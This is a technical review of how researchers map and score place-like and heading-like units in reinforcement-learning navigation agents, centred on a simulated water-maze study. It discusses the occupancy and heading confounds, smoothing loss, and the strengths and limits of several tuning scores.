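# Measuring place and heading representations in reinforcement learning agents: what the scores detect and what they miss

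## Navigating agents and the brain cells they are compared with

Neural networks that learn to navigate to a goal often develop units (single artificial neurons) whose activity depends on the agent's position or heading. Neuroscientists had found brain cells with the same property in rats decades earlier. Researchers who study artificial agents have borrowed the names of those cells, the practice of plotting activity against position, and many of the formulas for scoring the plots. It is less clear how much a high score reveals about how an agent navigates, and the answer depends on the agent, the task and the formula.

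### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

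$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at a given step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that will arrive in $n$ steps then has a return of $\gamma^{n-1}$, so the discount alone makes shorter routes better. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the return is about 0.75 for arriving in 30 steps and 0.30 for arriving in 120.

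The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. An actor-critic network learns the policy and the value together. One branch, the actor, outputs the action probabilities, and the other, the critic, estimates the value. Training makes an action more probable if it leads to a better return than the critic estimated, and less probable if the return is worse.

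Position and heading matter because most agents see only part of their surroundings at any moment, a setting formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard result that one observation does not determine the state of the environment, so the best action depends on the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has seen and done so far. Equivalently, it depends on the belief, $b_t = P(s_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of each possible state $s_t$ given that history. In an unchanging arena with a fixed goal, the state is just the agent's position and heading, so the belief is an estimate of both.

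Exact beliefs take too much computation in most tasks, so designers usually give the network a recurrent layer and let training determine what it retains. The layer's output at one step (the hidden state) feeds back in at the next. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such a memory can be enough by constructing a linear recurrent filter that reproduces the belief exactly, in logarithmic form, when each state leads to the next with certainty. Experiments are needed to tell whether training on reward alone leads a particular network to such a solution. The hidden state also has a fixed size, which *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) lists among the limits of recurrent designs.

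Memory matters for some navigators. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own movement to reach given coordinates in simulated houses. The agents succeeded in 95.1% of episodes in houses new to them. When the researchers cut the memory to a single step, success fell to nearly zero, and performance improved with longer memory up to about a thousand steps. This is a harsh test for a network that learned to rely on a longer memory, but agents trained from the start with only a 256-step memory also fell short. The movement sensor already supplied position and heading relative to the starting point, so the memory had to supply other information, chiefly where the obstacles were.

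The same researchers also trained an agent in one house with fixed coordinates. It memorised the shortest paths and reached every goal there, but failed completely in new houses. Good navigation in a familiar place is therefore weak evidence that an agent has an internal map.

### Place cells, head-direction cells and grid cells

The idea of such a map comes from animal psychology. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) on that year's prize in medicine traces it to Edward Tolman, who watched rats learn labyrinths in the mid-20th century and proposed that a "cognitive map" formed in their brains. At the time, nobody knew how nerve cells might represent such a map.

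John O'Keefe discovered place cells in 1971 by recording single cells in the hippocampus of rats that moved freely around a room. Some cells became active whenever the rat was in one particular part of the room, and different cells covered different parts. The region where a place cell fires is called its place field. In foraging rats, the cell fires there whichever way the animal faces (Dickmann, Korte and colleagues, 2026, *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*). In a different environment, the same cell fires at a different location, which neuroscientists call remapping.

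A head-direction cell fires most when an animal's head points in one particular direction, almost regardless of where the animal is. James Ranck discovered these cells in the 1980s, according to *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space*, and Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) gave the first full description in *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats*. About 26% of the cells they recorded in the postsubiculum, a region next to the hippocampus, were head-direction cells. Each cell's firing rate fell linearly on either side of its preferred direction, and the cell was nearly silent outside a range of about 90 degrees.

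Grid cells fire at many places. They are in the entorhinal cortex, which connects to the hippocampus. May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group reported in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) that each cell became active at every corner of a regular lattice of equilateral triangles covering the floor. Neighbouring cells had lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted in position. The activity of one grid cell leaves the animal's position ambiguous. Dickmann and colleagues explain that cells with different spacings can resolve the ambiguity together, because their lattices all coincide at only one spot in the local environment.

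The cell types also overlap. Some entorhinal cells fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction (*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, 2026, a review of theories of the grid code).

### Why the cells became templates

An agent with a partial view has to estimate its position and heading, the quantities that place cells and head direction cells respond to. Researchers can also measure a network's units the way neuroscientists measure these cells, by averaging a unit's activation at each location instead of a cell's spikes. In a network, they can record every unit.

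The comparison became compelling once networks developed patterns that nobody had designed in. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained 100 recurrent units to output a simulated animal's coordinates, given only its speed and direction. After training, some units fired on a lattice, others along walls or in bands, and others according to heading. In the same year, DeepMind (2018) announced grid-like units in a network that learned to localise itself from movement signals. Both networks learned from correct answers about position rather than from reward.

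*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) reports place fields in an agent that learned a maze from reward and first-person vision. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network in which grid and place fields robustly appeared together across 1,000 training configurations, though place fields dominated in some regimes.

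A match with brain cells is less surprising the more of it the designers supplied. Cueva and Wei fed heading directly into their network, so its heading-tuned units are less surprising than its grid-like units, which arose although the input contained nothing periodic. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (2026) goes furthest by hard-coding eight units with preferred headings, so heading tuning in that layer is not evidence about learning.

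The templates also favour regular patterns. Most of the units that Cueva and Wei could not put in a named class still responded stably to location, but irregularly. The shape of a unit's map also does not establish what the unit does. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* draws on perturbation experiments that link biological grid cells to path integration, the tracking of position by adding up one's own movements. A similar map in an artificial unit does not provide such evidence. The terms place-like, heading-like and grid-like therefore describe only a unit's activity pattern. A place-like unit is most active in one region, a heading-like unit is most active when the agent faces one direction, and a grid-like unit has many peaks of activity on a regular lattice.

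### A simulated water maze

The Morris water maze is a standard test of rodent navigation. A mouse swims in a round pool of opaque water that hides a platform, and over repeated trials it learns to use the surrounding cues to reach the platform faster. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023; published in *Neural Networks*, 2024) simulates the task in two dimensions. The study is a useful running example because it is small enough to follow in full and covers behaviour, place and heading in the same agents. Liu and Borisyuk also note that their scores are not designed to detect periodic patterns.

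The arena is a square, 300 by 300 in arbitrary units, with an invisible 20-by-20 platform in the south-east corner that covers less than half a percent of the floor. Twelve sight lines fan out from the agent's head across one radian (about 57 degrees), and each returns the colour and distance of whatever it hits, so an observation is 24 numbers. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or do nothing. A forward move covers 10 units and a turn 0.2 radians, so crossing the arena takes 30 steps and turning to face the opposite way takes about 16. An episode ends with a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the platform, or with no reward after 200 steps. Each episode starts at a random position and heading, at least 50 units from the platform's centre.

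Liu and Borisyuk tried seven arrangements of coloured walls and posters and focused on a hard one, in which the only landmark is a small poster on the north wall. The four walls otherwise look alike, and an agent looking squarely at a plain stretch of wall gets the same twelve distances wherever it stands along that stretch. To go straight to the platform from there, the agent has to find the poster or remember where it was. An estimate of position and heading would help but is not strictly necessary, since the agent can also circle at a set distance from the walls until it runs into the platform.

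The network begins with a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent layer, with 16 units in the report's sense of single neurons.

 

Its output feeds two branches, the actor and the critic, each with two further layers of 16 units. Liu and Borisyuk recorded the first layer of the actor branch. They trained every agent for 3 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. A hundred copies of the agent gathered experience in parallel, and in most experiments the network updated after every 1,600 steps. Batches of 3,200 or more worked better, but the researchers chose the smaller size so that extra training tasks could still improve performance. Their baseline agents are therefore weaker than they could have been.

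To describe behaviour, Liu and Borisyuk sorted whole trajectories into five types:

- direct: the agent goes to the platform with few detours;
- indirect: it gets there after some detours;
- corner test: it heads for a corner, usually the one most nearly in front of it, and corrects course if the platform is elsewhere;
- circling: it loops around the arena on a track likely to hit the platform;
- stuck: it barely moves from where it started.

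They count the first three as spatial strategies. An image classifier trained on 100 to 200 hand-labelled examples of each type sorted the episodes. It agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time, and over 90% when it only had to separate spatial from non-spatial strategies. The labels describe only the path, so an agent that guesses correctly can get the same label as one that knows where the goal is. In an arena whose symmetrical colours made two corners indistinguishable, half of the episodes counted as direct simply because the agent tried the right corner first.

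Some agents also had an auxiliary task, an extra prediction or reward alongside the main goal.

| Kind | Task | What the agent predicts or earns |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Goal distance | Distance to the platform's centre |
| Numerical | Angle distance | Angle between its heading and north, east or both |
| Numerical | Terminal prediction | Steps left in the episode |
| Categorical | Left-right turn | Which way is the shorter turn to north, east or both |
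| Categorical | Faced wall | Which of the four walls it most nearly faces |
| Categorical | Quadrant position | Which quarter of the arena it is in |
| Reward | Distance reward | Up to 0.0015 per step, rising with closeness to the platform |
| Reward | Explore bonus | 0.01 for each new square of a 5-by-5 grid it enters |

For the numerical and categorical tasks, the simulator supplies the right answer during training and the network learns to reduce its error. These predictions come from the actor branch, downstream of the layer that Liu and Borisyuk recorded. A task such as faced wall can therefore train that layer's units to track heading, whether or not doing so improves the policy.

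### Three questions to keep apart

A unit in that layer might be most active when the agent faces south-east. Averaging its activity over many recorded episodes shows whether it varies with place or heading, and the scores summarize the result as a number.

To test whether activity carries usable information, we can measure how well a separate computation recovers position or heading from it, using one unit or many. A unit can follow heading on average but fluctuate so much that a single reading gives almost no information about heading. A periodic unit can be very regular and still leave several headings equally likely, though a group of such units might together resolve the ambiguity.

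Correlations in an intact network cannot show whether the agent uses the unit to navigate. The unit might have almost no influence on the choice of action, or it might serve only the auxiliary prediction. Testing this requires changing the unit's activity and checking whether the agent still finds the platform.

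## From recorded activity to maps of place and heading

An activation map shows a unit's average activity at each position (a place map) or for each facing direction (a heading map). Scores for place-like and heading-like units are calculated from these maps, so a distorted map distorts the score. Researchers choose which layer to record, what the agent does during the recording and how to average the results. Any of these choices can create a pattern in the map that does not come from the unit.

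### The water-maze procedure

Liu and Borisyuk made their maps from checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at particular points in training. At each checkpoint, they had the agent follow its policy from 216 starting conditions, which were the same for every agent. In 100 of these, the position and heading were random. The other 116 were evenly spaced along the edge of the arena, facing the centre (30 per wall, with the four shared corners counted once). They recorded every unit's activity at every step of each episode.

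For the place map, they lay a 30-by-30 grid of points over the arena. Each time step counts towards each grid point, with a weight that depends on the distance $d$ between the grid point $x$ and the agent's position $y$:

$$g(x,y) = \exp(-d(x,y)/\sigma), \qquad \sigma = 20$$

A step taken exactly at the grid point has a weight of 1. At a distance of 20, which is two forward moves, the weight is 0.37, and at 60 it is 0.05. If $z_j$ is the unit's activity at step $j$ and $N$ is the total number of steps in the 216 episodes, the value at grid point $i$ is

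$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} z_j\, g(x_i, y_j)$$

The last step is to subtract the average of all 900 values:

$$\tilde a_i = a_i - \frac{1}{900}\sum_{k=1}^{900} a_k$$

Values are then positive where the unit appears more active than average and negative where it appears less active. Heading maps use the same method, with 100 evenly spaced angles instead of grid points and the difference between two angles instead of the distance.

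With the 200-step limit, the 216 episodes supply at most 43,200 time steps, or an average of 48 per grid point. A skilled agent finishes sooner, and at 30 steps per episode it supplies only about 6,500, or seven per grid point. If an agent gets stuck in one spot for 200 steps, that single episode adds as much data from that spot as a skilled agent gathers in six or seven episodes.

### Which layer to record

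Liu and Borisyuk chose the first actor layer because it gave the "most visually compelling" maps. Other layers of the same agents looked less spatial. Choosing a layer this way is sensible when exploring a network, but it means the maps are clear partly because the layer was selected for clarity.

In their later study, *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) instead recorded the recurrent layer of agents that could reach a goal by a long route or, when it was open, a shortcut. They chose this layer because it serves as the agent's memory and feeds both the actor and the critic, so it probably holds information useful to both.

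Lin and colleagues mapped several layers of one agent and found the strongest spatial tuning in the first layer after the memory. Liu and Borisyuk also found their clearest maps there, but two small networks are not enough to establish a rule. Similar-looking maps from different layers can also have different causes. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) examined a model that learned to predict movement through a maze. Units in both its recurrent state and its predictive layer had structured place maps, but the tuning could reflect the route so far in the recurrent state and the move the model was about to predict in the predictive layer.

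### What happens to a unit that never changes

A simple check on any mapping formula is to feed it a unit with constant activity. Such a unit carries no information about place, so its map should be flat. If $z_j = c$ at every step, the water-maze formula gives

$$a_i = c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} g(x_i, y_j)$$

The remaining sum is a smoothed version of occupancy, the amount of time the agent spends at each position. Subtracting the mean does not remove this occupancy pattern. The map of a constant unit therefore shows where the agent has spent its time, with the colours reversed if $c$ is negative.

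Units whose activity does vary have the same problem. For any unit, $a_i$ equals the smoothed occupancy at point $i$ multiplied by the unit's true weighted average activity there. Suppose the smoothed occupancy is 0.10 in a corner and 0.02 in the centre, and the unit's average activity is 0.4 in the corner and 0.6 in the centre. The formula gives 0.040 for the corner and 0.012 for the centre, so the unit appears more active in the corner even though it is more active in the centre.

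This criticism applies to the formula as printed. It is the same in the journal version and in the preprint that Liu and Borisyuk posted in 2023, but in both they describe the result as a weighted average, which would require dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. Their code may well have done that. In the shortcut study, the printed formula does divide by the weights:

$$h_i = \frac{\sum_t z_t\, w_{t,i}}{\sum_t w_{t,i}}, \qquad w_{t,i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x_i,y_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

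A unit with constant activity $c$ now gets the value $c$ everywhere, as it should. The weights are also Gaussian, so they fall off faster at long distances than the exponential weights in the water-maze study.

The shortcut study then standardises each map to a mean of zero and a variance of one. This makes it easier to compare the shapes of maps from units with very different ranges of activity, but it also hides how much each unit's activity originally varied. A unit whose activity varies by 0.001 across the arena can end up with the same map as one that varies by 0.5. For a perfectly constant unit, standardising means dividing zero by zero. *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (2026) handles this case by giving effectively constant maps an undefined score and leaving them out of the averages.

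### How the agent's route shapes the map

Liu and Borisyuk point out that their maps depend on the paths the agents take. Some maps from circling agents show the circle. With the printed formula, even a unit with constant activity would produce such a ring. Dividing by the weights would remove that cause, but not other possible causes. A circling agent passes through the middle of the arena mainly at the start of an episode, when its recurrent memory has had little time to build up. A unit that responds to the time since the start could therefore have different activity in the middle and on the ring without tracking position.

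In Lin and colleagues' agent, a unit that tracks elapsed time can develop a place field. The agent's memory is a fixed chain of units that passes each input along by one position per step. A unit about 40 positions down the chain becomes active roughly 40 steps after a particular visual feature appeared, wherever the agent is by then. If the agent wanders, that activity is spread over the maze, but if it always takes the same path after seeing the feature, the activity falls in one region and the unit gets a place field. Lin and colleagues note that activity late in the chain stays informative only if the policy settles on consistent paths.

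Routes also change during training. Between the fourth and fifth of six training stages, their agent learned a way around an obstacle and began spending more time in the lower right corner before going to the goal. A change in a unit's map between two checkpoints may therefore come from a change in the unit or only from a change in the agent's route.

### When heading looks like place

Occupancy is the easier problem to correct. A harder one arises when the agent faces different ways in different places.

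A unit that responds only to heading can appear to prefer a place if the agent always swims straight to a platform in the south-east corner. If the unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between the agent's heading and south, it is 1 when the agent faces south and 0 when it faces east. The activity is therefore 1 north of the platform, where the agent swims south, 0 west of the platform, where it swims east, and 0.71 on the diagonal from the north-west corner. The place map rises smoothly from the south-west to the north-east, like the map of a unit that prefers the north-east. Dividing by occupancy does not remove this pattern, since every value on the map is a correct average. The 116 starting conditions on the walls strengthen it, because an agent that starts at the north wall begins by facing south or close to it.

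A response to place can also be mistaken for a response to heading. A unit that responds only when the agent is in the north-east would appear to prefer south on a heading map.

Peyrache, Schieferstein and Buzsáki (2017), in *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code*, documented this confusion in mice. Close to a wall, a mouse cannot face every direction equally often, so head-direction cells in the thalamus fired most along the two walls parallel to their preferred direction, and their activity seemed to carry information about place. To find out how much of this information was spurious, the researchers simulated spikes that depended only on the animal's actual heading and the cell's heading curve, then subtracted the place information in the simulated spikes from that in the real ones. Little was left for the thalamic cells, but some cells in the postsubiculum kept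 place information. One of them fired mostly along the east wall and not the west, a difference that heading alone could not explain.

The spurious link between heading and place was stronger in a maze with several arms, where the mice could move less freely. A trained agent travelling to a fixed goal moves more like a mouse in that maze than like a mouse exploring an open box, so the problem is likely to be worse for navigating agents than for foraging animals.

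### Remedies from neuroscience

Neuroscientists normally divide a cell's activity by occupancy, the time the animal spent at each place or heading. According to Grieves (2023), in *Estimating neuronal firing density*, the most common method is to count the spikes and add up the time in each small square of the arena, smooth both, and divide the spikes by the time. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) applies the same correction to artificial units, dividing a unit's total activation in each square by the time the agent spent there. For headings, *Multiscale relevance and informative encoding in neuronal spike trains* (2020) divides the spikes in each 9-degree range by the time the animal faced that way. The correction also matters in the water maze because, as Liu and Borisyuk remark, east is often the direction their agents face most on the way to the goal.

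Smoothing spikes and occupancy by different widths before dividing can bring back a little of the problem. *Grid-cell firing fields lack local sixfold symmetry* (2026) smooths spikes with a width of 5 centimetres and occupancy with a width of 4 centimetres, because spikes are sparser. As a result, a cell that fires at a constant rate gets a map that isn't perfectly flat where occupancy changes sharply. The widths are close, so the error should be small.

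Dividing by occupancy is also unreliable where the animal spent little time. A burst of activity during one brief visit can produce a very high average, so the 2026 grid-cell study raises the lowest occupancy values to a floor before dividing. Smoothing can also fill unvisited places with values from their surroundings, which Grieves calls "fictional". Grieves lists fixes such as requiring a minimum time in each square or blanking squares the animal never entered. The water-maze procedure instead assigns a value to all 900 grid points, regardless of where the agent went.

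Some studies set a minimum for the whole recording. *A Developmental Switch in Place Cell Accuracy Coincides with Grid Cell Maturation* (2015) used a session only if the rat had travelled more than 45 metres and visited at least 585 of the arena's 625 squares. It also discarded periods when the rat was nearly still, whereas the water-maze maps include every step a stuck agent takes. Simulations can collect much more data. *REMI* (2025), which models memory and path planning with a network, paused learning and ran the network along random paths until it had visited each location about 1,000 times on average.

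To separate place from heading, researchers fit both together. The position-by-direction method models a cell's firing rate as a place factor multiplied by a heading factor:

$$r(x,\theta) = p(x)\,q(\theta)$$

The method fits $p$ and $q$ to all the data at once, so the heading factor can account for firing that only seemed to depend on place. In *Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus* (2023), place cells kept their place fields after this correction, and ordinary head-direction cells lost most of their apparent place information. The method needs data from many combinations of place and heading. *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum* (2014) therefore used squares 18.5 centimetres wide, much larger than those on its ordinary maps, so that there were about as many places as directions.

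More general regressions can include other explanations for a unit's activity. *Distinct codes for environment structure and symmetry in postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices* (2024) modelled each cell's firing from the animal's heading, its speed, and the distance and bearing of the arena's centre, then tested the predictions on held-out data. The same approach would work for artificial units, using a model for continuous activity instead of spike counts.

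If the agent always faces the same way at a given place, no statistical model can separate place from heading, because the data contain no cases that distinguish them. The agent gets closer to this situation as it navigates better.

### Placing the agent by hand

A simulator lets researchers record an agent at any place and heading they choose, which animal experiments don't allow. In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) put their trained agent at every point of a 25-by-25 grid, facing each of six directions, and recorded the units' activity. Every combination of place and heading occurs equally often, so a correlation between the two can't make a response to one look like a response to the other. They counted a unit as a place cell only if it had a single field whose centre stayed in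 the same place, to within 5% of the arena's size, whichever way the agent faced. Diekmann, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues (2023), in *CoBeL-RL*, built the procedure into a software toolkit.

Placing the agent directly at each location works well for Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's network because that network has no memory, so the current image fully determines each unit's activity. Liu and Borisyuk's network does have a memory, which would be empty for an agent placed this way, so the map would show how units behave in the first step of an episode. A map averaged over many different routes to each place would be more informative, and replaying fixed action sequences is one way to control those routes.

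Maps from natural behaviour are also worth keeping because they show what the units do while the agent is navigating, whereas forced placement can put the network in situations that don't arise when the agent moves on its own. Comparing both kinds of map for the same unit would show how much of its apparent place tuning depends on the agent's habits.

### Smoothing removes fine patterns

Smoothing reduces noise, but it also weakens any pattern that repeats over short distances, because each grid point averages over peaks and troughs alike. For a wave-like pattern in an evenly sampled arena, the loss has an exact form. If the pattern repeats every $\lambda$ units of distance, weights of $\exp(-d/\sigma)$ multiply its amplitude by

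$$A = (1 + k^2\sigma^2)^{-3/2}, \qquad k = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}$$

This is the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the weights, scaled to leave a constant unchanged. The table gives the remaining amplitude for the water-maze value of $\sigma = 20$, with a Gaussian of the same $\sigma$ for comparison. The values do not include effects at the walls.

| Period | Repeats across the arena | Left with exponential weights | Left with Gaussian weights |
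|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A grid-like unit loses slightly more amplitude than its spacing suggests. A triangular lattice is the sum of three waves, and its neighbouring peaks are about 15% further apart than the period of those waves. A lattice with peaks 100 apart therefore has waves with a period of 87, and keeps only about 18% of its amplitude. Map points about 10 apart could show much finer patterns, so their spacing is not the limiting factor.

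Standardising the map would restore the strength of a single pattern that was perfectly regular and free of noise, but real units usually mix several patterns. Suppose a unit has a broad gradient with a period of 300 and an equally strong fine pattern with a period of 60. After smoothing, the gradient is about ten times as strong as the fine pattern, and standardising scales both by the same factor. The map then looks like the map of a unit with one broad preference, and a score computed from it cannot recover what the smoothing removed.

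The right amount of smoothing depends on the firing pattern. Grieves tested mapping methods on simulated place cells whose true firing patterns were known, and found that too little smoothing exaggerated noise while too much obscured the place fields. Larger fields generally needed more smoothing. The simulated cells had place fields rather than lattices, so the recommended settings may be too coarse for periodic units. The 2026 transformer study uses no smoothing because its units can be queried directly, without noise, at each point of a 64-by-64 grid.

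The amount of smoothing applied to heading maps in the water-maze study is unclear. Liu and Borisyuk say that the equations are identical to those for place and give no separate width. They express angles in radians, so two headings can differ by at most 3.14. With $\sigma = 20$, the weights would all lie between 0.85 and 1, and a unit with one smooth peak per turn would keep only about 3% of its amplitude. They may have used another width or measured the differences in degrees. A width of 20 degrees would preserve about 89% of the amplitude of a single smooth peak, but only about a third of the amplitude of a pattern that repeats four times per turn.

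## Scoring how place-like a unit is

A place map in the water-maze study has 900 values, and each agent has 16 maps per layer at each checkpoint. Researchers reduce each map to one number so they can follow training or compare agents. Liu and Borisyuk devised one score for their water-maze agents and another for their shortcut agents. Other groups use spatial information, a measure from rat experiments.

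The three scores measure different properties of a map. The spatial representation score is high when activity of the same sign is clustered together. Mean local variance is low when neighbouring points have similar values. Spatial information is high when activity is concentrated in a small part of the arena, wherever that part is. The scores mostly agree for a unit with one broad region of activity, but they can disagree widely for small place fields, periodic maps and noise.

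### The spatial representation score

Liu and Borisyuk start from the water-maze map, in which a positive value $\tilde a_i$ means that the unit appears more active than average at point $i$. They take every pair of points with positive values, multiply the two values, and give the product a weight that shrinks with the distance $d$ between the points:

$$S_+ = \sum_{\substack{i,j \\ \tilde a_i>0,\ \tilde a_j>0}} e^{-d(x_i,x_j)/\sigma}\,\tilde a_i \tilde a_j, \qquad \sigma = 50$$

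The same sum over pairs of negative points is $S_-$, which is also positive because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The spatial representation score is

$$S = \frac{S_+ + S_-}{\sum_i \tilde a_i^2}$$

The width of 50 is separate from the width of 20 used to make the map. The weight is 0.82 for two points 10 apart, 0.37 for points 50 apart, and 0.05 for points 150 apart. The formula excludes pairs with opposite signs.

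Liu and Borisyuk designed the score to be high when the positive and negative areas are well separated and strong values of the same sign lie close together. They add that a different definition could emphasise other kinds of map. Multiplying the map by a constant, even a negative one, leaves $S$ unchanged because the score is divided by $\sum_i \tilde a_i^2$. A unit that is inactive only in one corner therefore scores the same as a unit that is active only there. This is reasonable for an artificial network, where the next layer can use a drop in activity as easily as a rise.

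If the sums are read literally, they count each pair of points in both orders and pair each point with itself, so $S$ is at least 1 for any map. On a 30-by-30 grid with points 10 apart, $S$ cannot exceed about 133, the combined weight of all the points measured from the middle of the arena. No realistic map comes near either limit, so neither is a useful benchmark.

The kernel width matters more. With a very narrow kernel, only the self-pairs count, and every map scores 1. With a very wide kernel, every pair has a weight of 1, so the location of the activity has no effect, and a map split into a positive and a negative half and a fine checkerboard both score 450. At the published width of 50, those two maps score about 77 and 50, and at a width of 20 they would score about 19 and 11.

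The printed description is ambiguous about how to count pairs of points and how far apart the grid points are. If the code counts each pair of different points once and leaves out the self-pairs, the score becomes $(S-1)/2$. If the grid points run from wall to wall, they are 10.3 apart instead of 10, which lowers typical scores by about 5%. Neither ambiguity affects the comparisons below, but they make it risky to compare values of $S$ from different studies.

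### Mean local variance

For the shortcut agents, Liu and Borisyuk wanted to measure how consistent a map is from one point to the next. They place a 5-by-5 window at every possible position on the standardised map, which has a variance of one, calculate the standard deviation of the 25 values inside, and average the results. A 30-by-30 map has 26 × 26 = 676 window positions, so

$$M = \frac{1}{676}\sum_{w}\sqrt{\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i\in w}(\tilde a_i-\bar a_w)^2}$$

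where $\bar a_w$ is the average inside window $w$. The quantity is an average standard deviation, despite its name. A low value means a smooth map, which Liu and Borisyuk take as a sign that the unit encodes location more strongly. They suggest that a unit with a noisy map may be encoding something else.

A map with no structure wider than the window scores about 1, because each window contains nearly all of the map's variation. Very smooth maps score close to 0. For example, a linear gradient across the whole arena scores about 0.16.

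The window covers roughly 50 by 50 units of the arena, and its size determines which patterns count as smooth. A checkerboard with squares 50 units wide scores 0.90 with 5-by-5 windows and 0.56 with 3-by-3 windows. Smoothing the map more heavily when constructing it also lowers the score, even for a unit with no spatial tuning.

Local variance measures how smooth a map is, and a smooth map could equally show a place field, a gradient or a response to walls. Liu and Borisyuk sorted the maps from all their shortcut agents into 12 clusters, including clusters with high or low activity in the corridor, in the goal corner or along the edges. Mean local variance was mostly similar across the clusters, and every cluster contained both smooth and noisy maps.

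### Spatial information

Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues introduced spatial information in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*. It measures how much an observer who cannot see the rat learns about its position from a single spike of a cell. If the cell fires only in the left half of the arena, and the rat spends half its time there, a spike halves the possibilities and so gives 1 bit. If the cell fires only in one quarter, and the rat spends a quarter of its time there, a spike gives 2 bits.

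For the general case, divide the arena into bins. Let $p_i$ be the share of time the animal spends in bin $i$, $\lambda_i$ the cell's average firing rate there and $\bar\lambda=\sum_i p_i\lambda_i$ its overall rate. The information per spike is

$$I = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}\,\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}$$

Multiplying by $\bar\lambda$ gives the information in bits per second. To derive the formula, Skaggs and colleagues consider an interval $\Delta t$ so short that the cell fires at most once. The probability of a spike is $\lambda_i\Delta t$ in bin $i$ and $\bar\lambda\Delta t$ overall. They put these probabilities into the definition of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and drop the terms that become negligible as $\Delta t$ shrinks.

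The result holds only for short intervals. A cell rated at 5 bits per second supplies about 0.1 bits in 20 milliseconds, but less than 5 bits in a full second, because later spikes carry some of the same information as earlier ones. The derivation also assumes that the statistics of position and firing are stable over time. An agent that starts at a random point and swims to a fixed goal violates this assumption within an episode, so the formula describes its pooled recording rather than any particular moment of a trial.

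The same formula works for heading, speed or any combination of variables. One typical place cell conveyed 1.82 bits per spike about location and 0.37 about head direction. It conveyed 1.92 about the two together, hardly more than about location alone, so Skaggs and colleagues concluded that the cell had no detectable directional preference.

The score is zero when a cell fires at the same rate everywhere. Its maximum is $\log_2(1/p)$ for the least-visited bin, or 9.8 bits for 900 equally visited bins. Small samples push estimates upward. For example, a cell that fires only once on a track with 20 equally visited bins gets the maximum of 4.3 bits, although one spike is no evidence of a place field.

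Researchers guard against this bias in several ways. *Phase information is conserved in sparse, synchronous population-rate-codes via phase-to-rate recoding* pools spikes from 20 simulated runs and leaves out cells with fewer than eight spikes. Skaggs and colleagues shifted the spikes in time relative to the rat's path, recalculated the score, and repeated this 100 times. They counted a cell as spatial only if its real score was more than 2.29 standard deviations above the average score from the shifted spikes. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* uses 1,000 such shifts per cell.

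#### Applying it to artificial units

Artificial units have continuous activity instead of spikes. Lin and colleagues, whose agent learned a maze using a fixed chain of memory units, replace the firing rate with average activity per time step:

$$I_{\text{step}} = \sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i\,\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}$$

They describe $I_{\text{step}}$ as the average reduction in uncertainty about position at each step. That interpretation is exact only if activity behaves like the probability of a rare event. Doubling a unit's activity everywhere doubles $I_{\text{step}}$ but adds no information about position. The per-spike version divides by $\bar\lambda$, which removes this dependence on scale.

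The score still depends on the unit's baseline activity. A unit with activity 1 in one half of the arena and 0 in the other scores 1 bit. If its activity is 2 and 1 instead, it scores 0.08 bits, although without noise the two halves are just as easy to tell apart. Because negative activity has no logarithm, the formula suits layers whose output cannot fall below zero, such as the layer where Lin and colleagues found the strongest tuning. A gated recurrent unit's output lies between −1 and 1, so researchers would have to shift or clip it first, and the size of the shift would largely determine the score.

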